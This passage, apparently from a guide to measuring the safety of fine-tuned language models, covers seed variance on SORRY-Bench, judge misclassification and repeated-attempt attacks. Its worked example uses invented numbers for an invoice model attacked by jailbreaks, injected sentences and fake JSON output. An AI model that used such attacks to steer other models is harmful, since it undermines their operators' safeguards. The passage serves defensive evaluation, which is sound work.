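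Uncorrected comparisons can mislead. *evalci* (2026) re-analyses a public comparison of many models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction.

### How much do training runs vary?

A developer can't learn whether another training run would give the same result by testing one model on more prompts. Fraser and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly with five random seeds each. They saved a version after each of five epochs and gave every version the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench. There were 150 versions in total, including those from models trained on their own answers.

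After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another, even though the data and settings were identical. Fine-tuning raised compliance substantially in every combination of model and dataset, but a single run would not have given a reliable estimate of the increase.

This was the most extreme case they found, so it gives a cautious estimate of the noise. The range of five random results is typically about 2.3 standard deviations, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. With k runs of each model and a standard deviation of σ between runs, the team can reliably detect differences no smaller than about 2.8σ√(2/k), even with unlimited prompts.

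| Runs of each model | Detectable difference if σ = 2 points | Detectable difference if σ = 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

The true requirements are somewhat higher when there are few runs, because the team also has to estimate σ from them. With one run, it can't estimate σ at all. Alderete and colleagues cite a simulation in which comparing single runs led to a false finding of improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real improvements.

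The final interval should reflect noise from both the training runs and the requests. The team can repeatedly resample both with replacement, recalculate the difference each time, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Small choices in the test procedure can also affect the results. Fraser and colleagues found that the Llama models had higher average compliance at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the results across seeds overlapped so much that a single run at each temperature could have shown the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on Mistral.

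Compliance also rose or stayed high with more epochs, unlike in most of the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. The two teams used different learning rates and measures of harm, so it's unclear what caused the difference.

A provider's moderation can also complicate testing of models fine-tuned through its service. When Fraser and colleagues tested a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI warned them that their account had generated political campaign material, almost certainly because of SORRY-Bench's questions on that topic. The researchers dropped ten questions. The model's results also differed so much from those of the open models that they suspected hidden extra moderation.

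### Can the scorer read the answers?

A scoring program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" would count {"status": "declined", "items": []} as compliance. It could also count a harmful answer as a refusal if the answer contains an apology.

Judges that are language models can also misread short answers, as Llama Guard did when it labelled the one-word reply "FALSE" unsafe. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the style of answers can raise the share of harmful ones that a judge misses by up to 24 percentage points.

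Kaplan argues that a judge's biases mostly cancel out when it rates a model before and after a change, provided those biases stay the same. That assumption is reasonable when the answers keep the same format, but less so when fine-tuning changes the format. In the invented example below, the judge catches 90% of harmful answers in prose but only 50% in JSON, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers in both.

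| Invented example | Prose model | JSON model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really harmful | 10% | 20% |
| Answers the judge flags | 10.8% | 11.6% |
| Share of flagged answers that are harmful | 83% | 86% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are harmful | 1.1% | 11.3% |

The judge reports almost no change, although the JSON model is twice as harmful. The team can discover this by reading a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers from each model. If the judge flags a share f of the answers, and p of the flagged answers and m of the unflagged ones are harmful, the true rate is

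fp + (1 − f)m

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends correcting success rates with only the first part, fp. This removes false alarms but doesn't account for harm that was missed. In the example, the corrected rates would be 9% for the prose model and 10% for the JSON model, which still hides nearly all of the increase.

The paper is still a useful warning about judges. It compared the verdicts of four judges with human labels on more than 6,000 answers that four open models gave under attack. On a balanced set where guessing scores 50%, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Judges that agreed weren't necessarily right, so adding more of them might not help.

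These figures probably understate how well judges do in ordinary use, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That excluded most plain refusals, which are the easiest answers to judge. The paper also reports that 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers were really harmful, which is 22%, but prints 78% beside that number.

The invoice team should convert the JSON answers to plain text before anyone labels them, so the format doesn't reveal which model wrote them. Labeling 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers per model would be a sensible start. Even if none of the 100 unflagged answers is harmful, the true share of harmful answers among all unflagged ones could be about 3%, so detecting a small difference between models would need a larger sample.

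Labels should also record how harmful an answer is. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use against a relative. The benchmark counted both replies as compliance, but one was an almost harmless remark about the economy and the other was a string of abuse. A toxicity classifier scored them 0.04 and 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why fixed attacks give only a lower bound

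A fixed suite tests only particular attacks. A persistent attacker can use all of them and try others, so the measured success rate is a lower bound on what that attacker could achieve. The gap can be large. Even with Khan and P's first filter in place, choosing the best of 34 strings for each item raised success against Laya from 18% to 84%.

Models with the same average attack success rate can respond very differently to repeated attempts. Suppose every harmful request has a 10% chance of working on each attempt against one model, while against another model, 10% of requests always work and the rest never do. Both models have a 10% attack success rate on the first attempt. After 50 attempts at each request, the attacker will have succeeded on about 99.5% of requests with the first model and 10% with the second.

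Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat success on one attempt and success on the best of many as different quantities, which researchers shouldn't compare. The team should report both and fix the number of attempts in advance. For attacks that search for new text, such as GCG, it should run a separate search against each model with the same budget. Otherwise, suffixes optimised for the original model might fail on the fine-tuned one only because they were optimised for a different model.

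Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and the errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless answers 64% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports one comparison in which Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt, appeared to be the most successful but came last after correction for false alarms. The measured rate is therefore a lower bound only if the successes are real, so someone should read at least one flagged answer for each request.

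### Reading a set of results

The numbers in the next two tables are invented. They represent ten training runs of the JSON model and ten of the prose model, with 500 requests or invoices per attack family. The team decided in advance that a change of less than 5 points wouldn't matter.

| Attack family (invented numbers) | Original | Prose | JSON | JSON minus prose (95% interval) | Parse failures, prose → JSON |
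|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 4% | 10% | 17% | +7 (3 to 11) | 1% → 1% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 15% | 22% | 23% | +1 (−3 to 5) | 1% → 2% |
| Injected sentences | 30% | 31% | 19% | −12 (−16 to −8) | 1% → 13% |
| Fake JSON output (held out) | 34% | 33% | 46% | +13 (8 to 18) | 1% → 1% |
| Character edits | 25% | 24% | 27% | +3 (0.1 to 5.9) | 1% → 1% |
| Floods (held out) | 12% | 12% | 12% | 0 (−3 to 3) | 1% → 1% |

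| Other measures (invented numbers) | Original | Prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fields right, no attack | 78% | 95% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| Direct harmful requests refused | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Invoices given the most common answer | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful answers to direct requests, by hand | 4% | 10% | 16% |

The JSON format made the model more likely to comply with direct harmful requests. The JSON and prose models have the same over-refusal rate, so a shifted threshold doesn't explain the difference. They are also equally accurate on invoices, so lost capability probably doesn't explain it either. The hand count shows nearly the same increase as the judge. The JSON model is 13 points worse than the original, but the format accounts for only 7 of those points. The other 6 came from training on the invoices, regardless of format.

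The fine-tuned model is probably no more robust to injected sentences than the original. Attack success fell by 12 points, but parse failures rose by 12, so many of the attacks may now make the answer unreadable instead of changing it. The team can check whether the unreadable answers come from the same invoices on which the attack used to succeed. If they do, the attacker can no longer change the total on those invoices but can still stop them from going through.

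The result for character edits is inconclusive. Its interval just excludes zero, and its p-value is about 0.04. But that p-value is the fourth smallest of six, so Holm's correction requires it to be no more than 0.05/3, or about 0.017.

For jailbreak prompts, the team can claim that any change is negligible, not just that it failed to find one. The usual test for a negligible difference uses a 90% interval, which here runs from −2.4 to 4.4 points. This interval is within the 5-point limit the team set beforehand, as is the interval for floods.

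The most urgent problem is the fake JSON output, which now succeeds on nearly half of the invoices, and anyone who can send an invoice can use it. The team would have missed it by testing only the attacks they had prepared for. If they now train the model against fake JSON, it will no longer be a held-out attack family, and the next test will need a new one.
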